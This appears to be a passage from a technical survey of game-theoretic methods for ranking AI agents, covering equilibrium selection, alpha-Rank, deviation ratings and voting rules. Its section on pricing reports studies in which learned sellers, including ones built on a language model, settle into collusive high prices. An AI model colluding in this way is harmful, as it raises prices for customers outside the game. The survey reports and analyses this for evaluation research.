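The researchers' explanation is that a worst-case opponent can deceive a program that draws conclusions from its actions. Such conclusions can be useful against the opponents a program meets in training, so match results against those opponents would not reveal the problem. Changing the opponent from time to time had not prevented it.

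### When the equilibrium of a pool is good evidence

A pool doesn't have to contain every policy for its equilibrium to be hard to exploit. Suppose that for every policy π in the base game, some mixture q of pool policies does almost as well against each member of the pool, falling short by at most δ. If p is an equilibrium of the pool, then

u(π, p) ≤ u(q, p) + δ ≤ δ,

because no mixture from the pool earns more than 0 against p. The exploitability of p in the base game is therefore at most δ. This is the precise sense in which a pool can be broad enough: outsiders may play differently, as long as they don't achieve much that a combination of members could not. The KataGo pool failed this condition badly, since no combination of KataGo and an amateur comes close to winning 95.7% of games against KataGo.

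The skill of the pool's members matters as well as their variety. Rudolph and colleagues remark that in complex games, even a policy with low but positive exploitability tends to win reliably in practice. If people have spent years trying to beat the members of a pool, a new opponent is unlikely to beat the pool's equilibrium by accident. The evidence for this is much weaker if the pool holds ten checkpoints from one training run, because they may share a weakness that none of them can exploit.

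Researchers can broaden a pool by combining the policies from several training methods and measuring every method against the combined set. This catches weaknesses that one method missed and another found. But the result is only a lower bound on exploitability in the base game, and Wang, Ma and Wellman show that it can put methods in the wrong order. In simplified poker, fictitious play's mixtures were more exploitable than those of other methods in the base game but looked less exploitable in the combined pool. Their explanation is that one method's policies may exploit the others' without the reverse being true, so the combined pool exposes some methods' weaknesses and misses others'.

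Combined pools may also contain many specialists. Wang, Ma and Wellman suspect that the policies double oracle adds later in poker exploit the current equilibrium well but play poorly overall. Such policies belong in the pool because they rule out exploitable mixtures, but they make an average over the whole pool misleading. In Leduc hold'em, the exploitability of an equal mixture of double oracle's policies rose over much of the run, even though each new policy improved the pool's coverage.

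An evaluator can check for missing opponents by holding back some policies when computing the equilibrium and then playing them against it. If none of 60 independently drawn policies gains more than δ, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of policies from the same source would gain more than δ. This result applies only to the kind of opponents sampled. KataGo would have passed the check against ordinary strong Go players, but the check would not have found the adversaries, because they came from a search for KataGo's mistakes rather than from training to play Go well.

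## Games with shared interests or more than two players

When an evaluator ranks Go or poker programs, it makes little difference at the top which equilibrium the software returns, because the best policies score 0 against all of them. This stops being true when agents can gain or lose together, as they do when they negotiate, set prices or share a road. Such games lack four properties that two-player zero-sum games have:

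- Equilibria are no longer interchangeable. If two players follow different equilibria, both may do badly.
- Equilibria of the same game can pay different amounts.
- The equilibrium mixtures need not form a convex set, so the average of two of them may not be an equilibrium.
- Nobody has a fast general method for finding one. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, cite a 2009 proof that even close approximation is intractable in general, under a standard assumption of complexity theory.

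Adding players causes the same problems, even if the payoffs still sum to zero. Any two-player general-sum game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has only one move and loses whatever the other two gain in total. The original players face the same choices and payoffs as before, so the equilibria are the same.

Many poker programs learn by keeping their cumulative regret low. This regret is how much more they would have earned so far with the best fixed strategy. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game have low cumulative regret, their average play is close to a Nash equilibrium. *When Are We Near Nash?* (2026) points out that in general-sum games, low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition under which players may coordinate their choices. Low regret is therefore not enough to show that training in these games has come close to a Nash equilibrium.

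### Two driving conventions

Suppose a pool contains two driving policies, keep-left and keep-right. Two drivers who meet each get 1 if their policies match and 0 if they don't. Liu and colleagues use this example to explain why it is unclear which equilibrium an evaluator should choose.

The game has three symmetric equilibria, in which both drivers use the same mixture: both keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a coin. The coin toss is an equilibrium because both policies earn 0.5 against it, so neither driver gains by switching. A mixture that keeps left 75% of the time is not an equilibrium, because keep-left earns 0.75 against it, while the mixture earns only 0.625 against itself.

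| Equilibrium | Payoff to each driver | Regret of keep-left | Regret of keep-right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Everyone keeps right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half and half | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum-entropy rule picks the coin toss, which scores half as much as either convention. The choice has some logic, because a coin toss guarantees 0.5 against any opponent, more than any other mixture does. But it is a poor reference opponent, since both policies tie against it. Someone choosing software for cars in Britain, for example, should test it against traffic that keeps left.

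Clones can also make the rule switch equilibria. If the pool has *k* identical copies of keep-left, the equilibrium in which everyone keeps left has an entropy of up to log₂ *k* bits, and the half-and-half equilibrium has up to 1 + ½·log₂ *k* bits. These maximums are equal at *k* = 4, so the rule has no unique answer there. With five copies, the rule selects the equilibrium in which everyone keeps left, and the regret of keep-right rises from 0 to 1.

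Liu and colleagues give a similar example using Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets −12. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 11/12. If both players get a second copy of "go straight", the maximum-entropy rule instead selects an equilibrium in which one driver always swerves and the other never does. Its entropy is only slightly higher, at 1 bit compared with 0.994 for the original equilibrium. Considering only symmetric equilibria would prevent this switch in Chicken, but it doesn't help with the driving conventions.

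### An equilibrium of defectors

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a pool of policies for a ten-round match contains always-defect and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The table gives the row policy's total.

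| | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 |

Against tit-for-tat, always-defect earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Tit-for-tat earns 30 against itself, so everyone playing tit-for-tat is an equilibrium. Everyone playing always-defect is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched to tit-for-tat would earn 9 instead of 10.

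The game also has a mixed equilibrium. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat with probability *x*, always-defect scores 10 + 4*x* and tit-for-tat scores 9 + 21*x*. These are equal at *x* = 1/17. Since the other two equilibria have zero entropy, the maximum-entropy rule selects this one. Each player then chooses always-defect 94% of the time and scores 10.24 points on average, about a third of the score from mutual cooperation.

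Always-defect is therefore an equilibrium policy with a regret of 0, and it never loses a match. But it does badly on joint welfare, since two copies earn 20 points between them out of a possible 60. If an evaluator recorded only who scored more in each match, the meta-game would become zero-sum and its equilibrium would put all its probability on always-defect.

Longer matches make the maximum-entropy result worse. With *n* rounds, the mixed equilibrium plays tit-for-tat with probability 1/(2*n* − 3). In a 100-round match, players who cooperate each score 300 points instead of about 100, but the probability of tit-for-tat falls to 0.5%.

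The cooperative equilibrium also depends on certain opponents being missing from the pool. A policy that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects earns 32 against tit-for-tat, so tit-for-tat is not a best response to itself in the base game. A policy that starts defecting one round earlier is a better response to that policy, and so on back to the first round. In every Nash equilibrium of the ten-round base game, both players defect throughout. Always-defect would pass double oracle's stopping test and tit-for-tat would fail it, so a thorough search for missing opponents does not lead to a cooperative equilibrium here.

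### Solving for the negotiators' equilibrium

Li and Wellman built their evaluation method for general-sum games like these. In their negotiation game, two players divide a pool of three kinds of goods. Each player has private values for the goods, chosen so that the whole pool is worth 10 to each. The players take turns making offers, and both get nothing if they never agree. Because the players may value the goods differently, a deal can be worth more than 5 to each.

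Of the two versions mentioned earlier, the one with no penalty for delay allows ten rounds. The other allows 30, with a 12.5% chance of breakdown in each round and a 6.5% fall in the value of a deal.

The table has 17 rows: 14 learning methods, the hand-written negotiators Tough and Soft, and a player that chooses at random. The researchers resampled the training seeds to produce a million versions of the table and computed an equilibrium for each.

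A linear program can't find these equilibria. Each policy must either have no mass or earn as much as the best policy does, and linear constraints cannot express an either-or condition. Li and Wellman add a switch b_π for each policy, which is 1 if the policy is outside the support and 0 otherwise. Let σ(π) be the policy's mass, u_π its payoff against the mixture, u* the equilibrium payoff and U the largest difference between payoffs in the table. The conditions are

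u_π ≤ u*, u* − u_π ≤ U·b_π and σ(π) ≤ 1 − b_π.

When the switch is 0, the first two conditions force u_π to equal u*. When it is 1, the third condition forces the mass to 0. The program maximizes entropy over the mixtures that satisfy these conditions. It is a mixed-integer program because some of its variables can only be 0 or 1. With 17 policies there are 131,071 possible supports, which a solver can handle, but the number doubles with every policy added.

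The method replaces the entropy curve with short straight segments, which makes the rest of the problem linear, and accepts a mixture whose entropy is within 0.05 of the maximum. The maximum-entropy equilibrium of a general-sum game may not be unique.

### Regret, average payoff and welfare

Each method gets three scores: regret against the maximum-entropy equilibrium, average payoff against all 17 rows weighted equally, and a welfare score. The welfare score is the method's payoff against the equilibrium mixture multiplied by the mixture's payoff against the method, so it is high only if both sides do well. The table covers eight of the 17 rows.

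| Method | Regret, no delay cost | Average payoff, no delay cost | Welfare, no delay cost | Regret, costly delay | Average payoff, costly delay | Welfare, costly delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-NaD with search | 0.002 | 6.16 | 44.0 | 0.000 | 6.15 | 43.7 |
| R-NaD | 0.045 | 5.98 | 42.0 | 0.045 | 6.12 | 44.1 |
| Independent PPO with search | 0.480 | 6.09 | 36.4 | 0.450 | 5.82 | 37.0 |
| Multi-agent PPO | 0.721 | 5.60 | 32.8 | 1.135 | 5.31 | 31.9 |
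| Fictitious co-play | 1.116 | 5.80 | 38.7 | 0.360 | 5.86 | 43.3 |
| Tough | 1.801 | 4.02 | 6.6 | 4.542 | 2.69 | 2.3 |
| Soft | 3.189 | 3.77 | 27.0 | 1.918 | 4.35 | 36.0 |
| Random | 4.274 | 2.39 | 12.0 | 4.161 | 2.37 | 12.6 |

(R-NaD is the equilibrium-seeking method that also appeared in the rock-paper-scissors tests. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method. Fictitious co-play trains an agent to work with partners of varying skill.)

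In both versions, the four methods with the lowest regret were among the top five for welfare. One likely reason for this overlap is that a negotiator who fails to reach deals loses money too, so regret penalises some of the same behaviour as the welfare score.

The rankings by regret and welfare disagree more about the other methods. Without a cost of delay, independent PPO with search, which ranked much higher by average payoff than by regret, came only twelfth by welfare. Fictitious co-play came fourteenth by regret but seventh by welfare. When delay was costly, fictitious co-play rose to sixth by regret and third by welfare, which Li and Wellman attribute to its tendency to agree readily.

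The conflict is clearest for Tough and Soft. In the version with no delay cost, Tough has the lower regret and the higher average payoff, but its welfare score is the lowest of all, below that of random play. The best methods' published welfare scores suggest that the equilibrium mixture earns about 6.6 against itself. Subtracting regret from this gives payoffs of about 4.8 for Tough and 3.4 for Soft, and dividing the welfare scores by these payoffs gives about 1.4 for Tough's opponent and 7.9 for Soft's. By this rough estimate, Soft's negotiations produce nearly twice as much in total as Tough's, but most of it goes to Soft's opponent.

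Li and Wellman also compared five trained networks with and without search (looking ahead during play), in both versions of the game. Search lowered regret in all ten comparisons and raised the welfare score in nine.

The researchers also recorded the best response to each method in the resampled tables. Several self-play methods, including both kinds of PPO, were often the best response to themselves. When a method is its own best response, everyone using it is an equilibrium of that table, just as everyone driving on the left is. Multi-agent PPO ranked tenth and fourteenth by regret in the two versions, but its regret would have been 0 if the evaluator had used the equilibrium in which everyone uses multi-agent PPO. Its low ranking therefore depends partly on the maximum-entropy rule for choosing an equilibrium.

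### Sellers that learn to collude

Cooperation between agents is not always good for other people. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) studies two sellers who set prices repeatedly. Each seller can undercut the other, but both earn more if prices stay high. The paper measures cooperation with a collusion index, which is 0% when average profits are at the competitive level and 100% at the monopoly level.

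Researchers used Q-learning to train 1,000 pricing policies in pairs, then sorted the policies into three types. Naive colluders kept prices high with their training partner but did badly against an opponent that exploited them. Robust colluders did well in both cases. Competitors colluded little even with their training partner. Each row of the meta-game combines a type with a learning rate, because the sellers keep adapting during the match. There are ten rows, including an untrained seller that starts from a random policy. A match lasts 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

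When both sellers had a cost of 1 per unit, it was an equilibrium for both to use fast-learning naive colluders, with a collusion index of about 70%. The maximum-entropy equilibrium mixed four rows and had an index of about 50%. The paper's text lists only three of those four rows. An appendix reports a second pure equilibrium, in which both sellers use fast robust colluders. The table shows seven of the ten rows. The competitive profit is 0.22 a round and the monopoly profit is 0.34.

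| Seller | Mass | Regret, in thousandths | Profit against its own type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive colluder, fast | 49% | 0 | 0.28 |
| Robust colluder, medium | 28% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Robust colluder, slow | 13% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Robust colluder, fast | 10% | 0 | 0.27 |
| Competitor, fast | 0% | 1.05 | 0.28 |
| Untrained, fast | 0% | 8.10 | 0.29 |
| Competitor, slow | 0% | 12.76 | 0.26 |

The sellers that cooperate best here do not have the lowest regret. Two untrained sellers earn more together than any other matched pair, and their collusion index reaches about 65%. But trained sellers exploit untrained ones easily, so untrained sellers have high regret. Slow robust colluders have a regret of 0, although two of them together earn only slightly more than the competitive profit.

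The problem with the driving conventions also appears in measured data from one of the study's variants. The researchers lowered sellers' initial profit expectations, which made the sellers less inclined to adapt towards cooperation. It was then an equilibrium for everyone to use slow naive colluders, so the colluders' regret against that equilibrium was 0. Against the maximum-entropy equilibrium, it was 10.6 thousandths, the second highest of the ten rows.

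The amount of collusion also depended on costs. When both sellers' costs fell to 0.8, undercutting became more attractive and collusion declined. When only one seller had the lower cost, that seller chose competitor strategies and collusion did not last. An earlier study found an index of about 76% between sellers with even more unequal costs, but it gave both sellers the same algorithm settings. Letting each seller choose its own strategy removed most of the collusion.

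Luo and colleagues also tested six sellers based on the language model GPT-5 mini, each with a different combination of instructions and past games in its prompt. These matches lasted 50 rounds and had only four price levels. Two of the six formed equilibria with profits close to those of full collusion. The seller with no past games and no strategic advice usually charged the competitive price, and its regret of 0.059 was the second highest. The ranking therefore puts the two colluders first and a seller that is good for customers near the bottom.

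### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The maximum-entropy rule is one of several ways to choose an equilibrium. Li and Wellman defend it by arguing that a more varied equilibrium rewards policies that do well against many kinds of rational opponent. Economists usually start from two other criteria, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used in their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection.

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it pays every player more than any other equilibrium does. Risk dominance takes account of what happens if the players fail to coordinate. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) gives the condition for a symmetric game with two policies, each of which is a best response to itself. Write u_ij for the payoff of policy *i* against policy *j*. Everyone playing policy 2 is risk-dominant if

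u_22 + u_21 > u_11 + u_12.

In other words, policy 2 does better against an opponent who is equally likely to play either policy.

For tit-for-tat the sum is 30 + 9 = 39, and for always-defect it is 10 + 14 = 24. Tit-for-tat is therefore both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, so both criteria select a different equilibrium from the maximum-entropy rule. The two criteria select different equilibria from each other if the payoff for cooperating with a defector is low enough. For example, if that payoff is −20 instead of 0, tit-for-tat scores −11 against always-defect, its sum falls to 19, and always-defect becomes risk-dominant.

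| Rule | Driving conventions | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma with a −20 payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | Left and right tie | Tit-for-tat, pays 30 | Tit-for-tat, pays 30 |
| Risk dominance | Left and right tie | Tit-for-tat, pays 30 | Always-defect, pays 10 |
| Maximum entropy | Half and half, pays 0.5 | 6% tit-for-tat, pays 10.24 | 57% tit-for-tat, pays 12.27 |

The maximum-entropy equilibrium gives tit-for-tat a higher probability when the exploited player's payoff is lower. Lowering that payoff improves always-defect relative to tit-for-tat, so the opponent must play tit-for-tat more often to keep the two strategies' expected payoffs equal.

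In practice, the two criteria often point the same way. *General Social Agents* (2025) applied a slightly modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure to 1,487 symmetric games, one of which had 10,051 symmetric equilibria. In 467 games there was only one to choose. In the other 1,020, the procedure selected a payoff-dominant equilibrium 328 times and a risk-dominant one almost every time. (The paper's count for risk dominance is 1,026, slightly more than the number of games left.)

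*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) compares the equilibrium with the highest payoff to the one that best protects a player whose opponent fails to coordinate. When these differ, the learning agents' attitude to risk determines which one they settle into in the long run. When one equilibrium is better on both counts, they settle into it whatever their attitude. Tit-for-tat is not better on both counts, even without the −20 payoff. It has the higher payoff when both players use it, but it gets only 9 after a failure to coordinate, while always-defect gets 14.

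### The limiting logit equilibrium

Risk dominance is simple to check for two policies but harder to apply to a large pool. Liu and colleagues use the limiting logit equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey defined in 1995. It starts from players who choose almost at random and follows them as they become more accurate. At temperature τ, each player chooses policy π with a probability proportional to

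exp(u(π)/τ),

where u(π) is the policy's expected payoff against the other players' current mixtures. At an infinite temperature, all policies are equally likely. As the temperature falls towards 0, players concentrate on the policies that earn most, and the path ends at a Nash equilibrium. Except in rare games with exact ties, the path leads to only one.

For the original prisoner's dilemma pool, the probability of tit-for-tat rises from 50% at infinite temperature to 52% at τ = 100, 77% at τ = 10 and 95% at τ = 5, and in the limit everyone plays tit-for-tat. With the −20 payoff, the path leads to always-defect. In a symmetric game with two policies like these, the path always leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium because it starts from an even mixture.

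The driving conventions are one of the exceptions. The path stays at an even mixture of left and right, and at τ = 0.5 two other branches split off towards left and right. If the payoff for keeping left were 1.01 instead of 1, the path would lead to everyone keeping left, but the maximum-entropy rule would still select a nearly even mixture.

The starting point makes the method sensitive to clones. If the pool contains 17 copies of always-defect, a uniform start gives tit-for-tat a probability of 1/18, which is below the 1/17 at which the two policies earn the same, so the path now leads to always-defect. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) describes the same kind of sensitivity by comparing the paths for a coordination game with one outside option and with two. Liu and colleagues avoid this sensitivity by starting from a mixture with maximum affinity entropy, which treats all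 copies of always-defect as one policy.

Their comparison of 17 language models shows that the results depend heavily on the selection rule. In their three-player game, the "king" and the "rebel" each choose a model. The king gains what the rebel loses, except that a rebel who picks the king's model always gets −1. The prompt player earns more when one answer is clearly better.

The researchers found 80 equilibria in which nobody randomises. They come from five combinations of a prompt and a king, each stable against any of the other 16 models. If an evaluator used one of these equilibria, a single prompt would determine the whole ranking. *Game Arena* (2026) raises a similar concern about its rankings for Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. A Nash equilibrium might concentrate on a single role and magnify the noise in that role's results, so the platform uses a correlated equilibrium instead.

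Liu and colleagues also compared their selected equilibrium with 127 other mixed ones, all of which gave different ratings. In a simulation, each player began by treating all 128 as equally likely and gradually shifted towards those with higher payoffs, given what the others were doing. After 10,000 steps, the selected equilibrium had the highest total expected payoff. This supports their claim that it is the least risky of the set, but the set contains only the equilibria that their search found.

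Less is known about which equilibrium this kind of method selects in general. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (2026) derives a selection rule for a related method with a logarithmic penalty, in games where players only need to match. If one outcome is better for everyone than every other, it scores best under that rule. The paper leaves open which equilibrium the logit path reaches in coordination games with more than two actions, so an evaluator with a large pool usually has to compute the equilibrium without knowing which kind the path favours.

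### Whose interests the ranking counts

When a game has several equilibria, the ranking reflects what the selection rule favours. Payoff dominance favours policies that do well when everyone cooperates, and risk dominance favours policies that are safer if players fail to coordinate. The maximum-entropy rule favours a more even mix of policies, even when that mix gives every player a lower payoff. The match results cannot show which of these properties matters most, because every rule uses the same table.

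An equilibrium that predicts behaviour well is not necessarily a good standard for judging it. The limiting logit equilibrium could be defended as less arbitrary because it describes how players might really learn, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that it approximates human play in some games. But in the prisoner's dilemma with the −20 payoff, it may correctly predict that players will defect, and a ranking based on that prediction would give always-defect a regret of 0 and tit-for-tat a regret of 21.

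Judging equilibria by the players' total payoff also ignores everyone outside the game. In the pricing study, the most profitable equilibria are the worst for customers. A regulator could account for customers by computing the equilibria from the sellers' profits and then comparing the prices customers would pay in each. Adding customers' losses to the payoffs makes less sense, because the sellers would still maximise profit, so the equilibrium of the altered table would not describe what they do.

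## Other ranking rules for the same match data

Some of the problems above come from the Nash equilibrium rather than from the matches. An evaluator can apply a different rule to the same payoff matrix, which may remove the choice between equilibria, break the tie at the top or handle more players. Each alternative has its own drawbacks. Game Arena, which ranks 39 language models, uses a much simpler rule than the equilibrium methods.

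### Alpha-Rank

α-Rank, mentioned earlier as a model of players who keep switching policies, needs only the payoff table. Omidshafiei and colleagues imagine a population of *m* players who all use the same policy. Now and then one of them tries another policy at random, which either spreads to everyone or dies out. Let *d* be the new policy's payoff against the old one, minus the old one's payoff against the new. The new policy takes over with probability

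(1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−mαd)),

or 1/m if *d* is 0. The parameter α controls how much payoffs matter. With 50 players and α = 0.1, the new policy takes over 9.6% of the time if *d* is 1, 2% if *d* is 0 and 0.07% if *d* is −1.

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. Each state is a policy that the whole population uses, and a policy's score is the long-run share of time the population spends on it. Every takeover has some chance of happening, so the population can get from any policy to any other. A finite chain with this property has exactly one long-run distribution, so the evaluator never has to choose between equilibria. With more players, each has its own population and a state is a combination of policies. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of combinations, but nobody has a fast general method for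 finding a Nash equilibrium of such games.

When α is close to 0, all policies score about the same. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend raising α until the ranking stops changing. At that point a winning policy almost always takes over and a losing one almost never does, so the ranking depends only on which policy wins each matchup, not by how much. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, the Nash equilibrium gives the moves probabilities of 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but α-Rank gives each move 1/3. It also gives 1/3 to each program in the Go cycle described earlier, whether the payoffs are win rates or log-odds, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide how to cap a perfect record.

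The disadvantage is that a 51% win rate counts as much as 99%, so a match close to 50% can still change the whole result, as it can for the Nash equilibrium.

Unlike the Nash average, α-Rank can separate policies that beat one another in cycles. Among 56 AlphaZero chess checkpoints, α-Rank ranked the last one first with a score of 0.39, and gave the runner-up 0.22. A checkpoint from 86% of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later ones.

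Clones change the scores, however. In the twelve-policy pool used earlier, A beats B, B beats the specialist X, and X beats A. With *k* copies of B, the large-α scores are

- A: k/(2k + 1)
- X and each copy of B: 1/(2k + 1).

With one copy, α-Rank gives each policy 1/3. With two, A gets 40% and the others 20% each, and with ten, A gets 48% and X 5%. The copies help A because it beats them all, and they hurt X because a population using X more often meets a policy that beats it. This effect is a fault if the copies are accidental duplicates. If they represent ten opponents that X will meet, α-Rank is more useful than the Nash equilibrium, which ranks X level with A.

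In games with shared interests, the result can also depend on how many populations the evaluator assumes. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, always-defect earns 14 points against tit-for-tat's 9. With one population, α-Rank compares these scores and gives always-defect nearly all the mass. With a population for each player, it compares how much a player loses by leaving each combination. A player loses 1 point by leaving mutual defection and 16 by leaving mutual tit-for-tat, so tit-for-tat gets nearly all the mass.

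### Deviation ratings

Marris and colleagues avoid the choice between equilibria in a different way, and their scores are also immune to clones. They start from a looser kind of equilibrium. Suppose a referee draws a combination of policies, one for each player, from a known distribution. Before seeing the draw, a player can opt out and commit to a policy of its own. If nobody gains on average by opting out, the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Write *a* for the referee's draw and a_−i for the part of it that concerns the other players. Player *i*'s gain from committing to policy π is then

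g_i(π) = average of u_i(π, a_−i) − u_i(a).

The method takes the payoff table for any number of players and solves a series of linear programs:

1. Find the distribution that makes the largest gain as small as possible.
2. Give the policies whose gains cannot go any lower those gains as their ratings, and hold them fixed.
3. Minimise the largest remaining gain, and repeat until every policy has a rating.

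Several distributions may solve a step, but they all produce the same ratings, because a rating is the smallest value a gain can reach and does not depend on which distribution is chosen. Adding a clone repeats a condition already in the program and creates new ways to divide the same probability. Neither changes which gains are possible, so the ratings stay the same.

In the example of the two driving conventions, the referee tells both drivers to keep left half the time and both to keep right the other half, so they always match and earn 1. A driver who commits to one side matches only half the time and earns 0.5. Keep-left and keep-right therefore both have a rating of −0.5, however many copies of keep-left the pool contains. Under the maximum-entropy rule, by contrast, five copies raised the regret of keep-right from 0 to 1.

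Marris and colleagues state that their ratings equal Nash averages, apart from a constant, in two-player zero-sum games. This holds when there is one equilibrium but can fail when there are several. In the earlier A, B, C, D pool, Nash averaging gave A and B a probability of 1/2 each, which put C at −2.0 and D at −2.1. The repeated program minimizes the larger of these two scores by giving A a probability of 9/19, which puts both at −2.05. The tie is arguably the better answer, because the match results gave no basis for ranking C above D.

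A unique rating can still come from an equilibrium that is bad for the players. Marris and colleagues choose the strictest equilibrium, the one where players lose the most by deviating, and argue that such equilibria tend to have higher payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma pool is an exception. The program has the referee choose mutual defection 16 times out of 17 and mutual tit-for-tat otherwise. The players average 11.2 points out of a possible 30, and both policies have a rating of −0.94.

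Ties at the top remain common. Marris and colleagues tested the method on August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks. In the game, two players each choose a language model and a third chooses a task. The first player earns its model's score minus the other's, the second earns the negative of that, and the third earns the size of the difference. Four models tied for first: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each stood out on a different task, such as code generation for Claude or summarising for Gemini. The tie describes the data fairly, but a customer who needs one general-purpose model still has to decide how much each task matters.

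The researchers also tested whether the ratings help select policies. They repeatedly discarded the worst quarter of a small pool and replaced it with random policies. Selecting by deviation rating brought the pool closer to an equilibrium of the full game in both a zero-sum and a general-sum test, while selecting by average payoff did so only in the zero-sum test.

### Kings, rebels and prompts

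Liu and colleagues also treat the choice of prompt as a player's move, in the game of king, rebel and prompt player introduced earlier. The input is a table of judgments about which of two models answered each prompt better. The rebel incurs a penalty for choosing the king's model. Without the penalty, both could always choose the same model, and the prompt player, who gains only when one answer is better, would have no reason to prefer one prompt over another. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to it from the selected equilibrium.

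They argue for this design on the grounds that a rating changes what developers work on. In their simulation, each model has a level in several independent skills, and each prompt divides its weight among those skills. One model's advantage over another on a prompt is the weighted difference in their skills. At every step, the researchers add the new model that would get the highest rating. In some runs, they also add the best of 64 random prompts.

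When developers maximised Elo, the models became narrower because developers kept improving the same skill. If the prompts put an average weight of 50% on coding, 30% on mathematics and 20% on writing, one unit of improvement raises a model's average result by 0.5 in coding, 0.3 in mathematics and 0.2 in writing. Coding still gives the largest gain at the next step, so developers keep working on it. The researchers chose new prompts by how well they separated the models on average, which made the problem worse because the models already differed most in the skill developers had been improving.

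When developers maximised equilibrium ratings, they shifted from improving one skill to improving another. The prompt player favours prompts that separate the models in the equilibrium. Once those models are equally good at coding, coding prompts no longer separate them, and another skill becomes more valuable. Over 32 trials, the models kept a broader range of skills.

The simulation shows a plausible mechanism, but it assumes that developers care only about the rating and that the skills are independent. It also treats specialisation as a failure, though if half of users' work is coding, a developer who concentrates on coding may serve them well. The case for equilibrium ratings is stronger when the prompts reflect who happened to submit them, or when someone can submit the same prompt many times.

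The three-player method still has two problems of the Nash equilibrium. Its ratings depend on the rule used to select an equilibrium, here the limiting logit equilibrium with affinity entropy, and a small number of prompts can determine most of the result. When the method used a coarse correlated equilibrium instead, the top three of the 17 models tied.

### Tasks as voters

Voting methods need less information because they use only the agents' ranking on each task. Lanctot and colleagues treat every task as a voter. An agent's margin over a rival is the number of tasks on which it does better, minus the number on which it does worse. Scores on different tasks don't have to be comparable, so nobody has to rescale them.

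In the earlier ten-game example, a program did better than a human on nine games and worse on one, and Nash averaging ranked the two equally. If each game gets one vote, the program wins nine to one. Voting has no adversary to choose the tenth game, and an evaluator who considers that game important can give it more votes. But the vote ignores the size of each win, so the program would still win if its nine leads were tiny and its one defeat enormous.

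Voting theorists classify methods by the properties each one guarantees. Borda gives points for each position in a ranking, and Copeland counts the rivals that an agent beats. Ranked pairs and Schulze resolve cycles in more elaborate ways.

| Method | An agent that beats every rival wins | Copies of an agent don't matter | If two sets of tasks agree on a winner, so does the combined set |
|---|---|---|---|
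| Borda | No | No | Yes |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No method that always names a definite winner can have both the first and the last property. Maximal lotteries avoid this conflict by returning probabilities. If M is the matrix of margins, a maximal lottery is a mixture p that satisfies

pᵀM ≥ 0,

which is the equilibrium condition used throughout this method, applied to majority margins instead of average payoffs. With an odd number of tasks and no ties, every margin is an odd integer, so the lottery is unique.

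To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues repeatedly remove the support (the models the equilibrium plays with positive probability) and solve the game again, as Czarnecki and colleagues did for board games. On AgentBench, GPT-4 beat every rival and ranked first alone, whereas Nash averaging had tied it with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Second through sixth place also went to one model each. The first tie was for seventh place, between two models with equilibrium probabilities of 56% and 43%.

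This method solves fewer problems when agents play each other. If each game counts as a vote and every pair plays 100 games, the margin is 100 × (2*w* − 1), where *w* is the win rate. The maximal lottery is then exactly the Nash equilibrium of the ordinary payoff matrix, so specialists can still receive much of the probability, and small errors can still change which agents receive any. If pairs play unequal numbers of games, margins can also favor agents that played more. An agent that wins 24 of 38 games has a margin of 10, while one that wins six of six has a margin of 6. Evaluators with such data should use win rates instead of counts.

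Liu and colleagues object that voting protects against copies of agents but not copies of tasks, since each extra task adds a vote. Lanctot and colleagues consider this useful because it lets the evaluator decide how much each task matters. Repeating tasks is a sensible way to set weights when the evaluator controls the task list, but it is a security problem on a website where anyone can submit prompts.

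### How well the rules predict and rank

Lanctot and colleagues tested voting rules on 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation. A full payoff table for its 52,958 players would have more than 10^33 entries, too many for equilibrium methods. They ranked the players using about 90% of the games and predicted the order of finish in the rest, repeating this for 50 random splits. Copeland made the fewest errors, and two versions of approval voting also did better than Elo, while Borda did worse. The average player appeared in only about four games, so the test mainly measures how the rules perform on sparse data.

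*Active Evaluation of General Agents* compared how quickly different rules recover a known ranking of eight agents as results arrive. The error below runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a rule leaves out any of the true top three agents or puts them in the wrong order. Each figure is an average over 10,000 samples.

| Rule | Artificial data | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.242 |
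| Elo | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet optimisation | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Maximal lotteries | 0.019 | 0.043 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.241 |

(Soft Condorcet optimisation adjusts ratings to reduce disagreements with the observed rankings. The Atari figure for Nash averaging is for a version that updates after every sample.)

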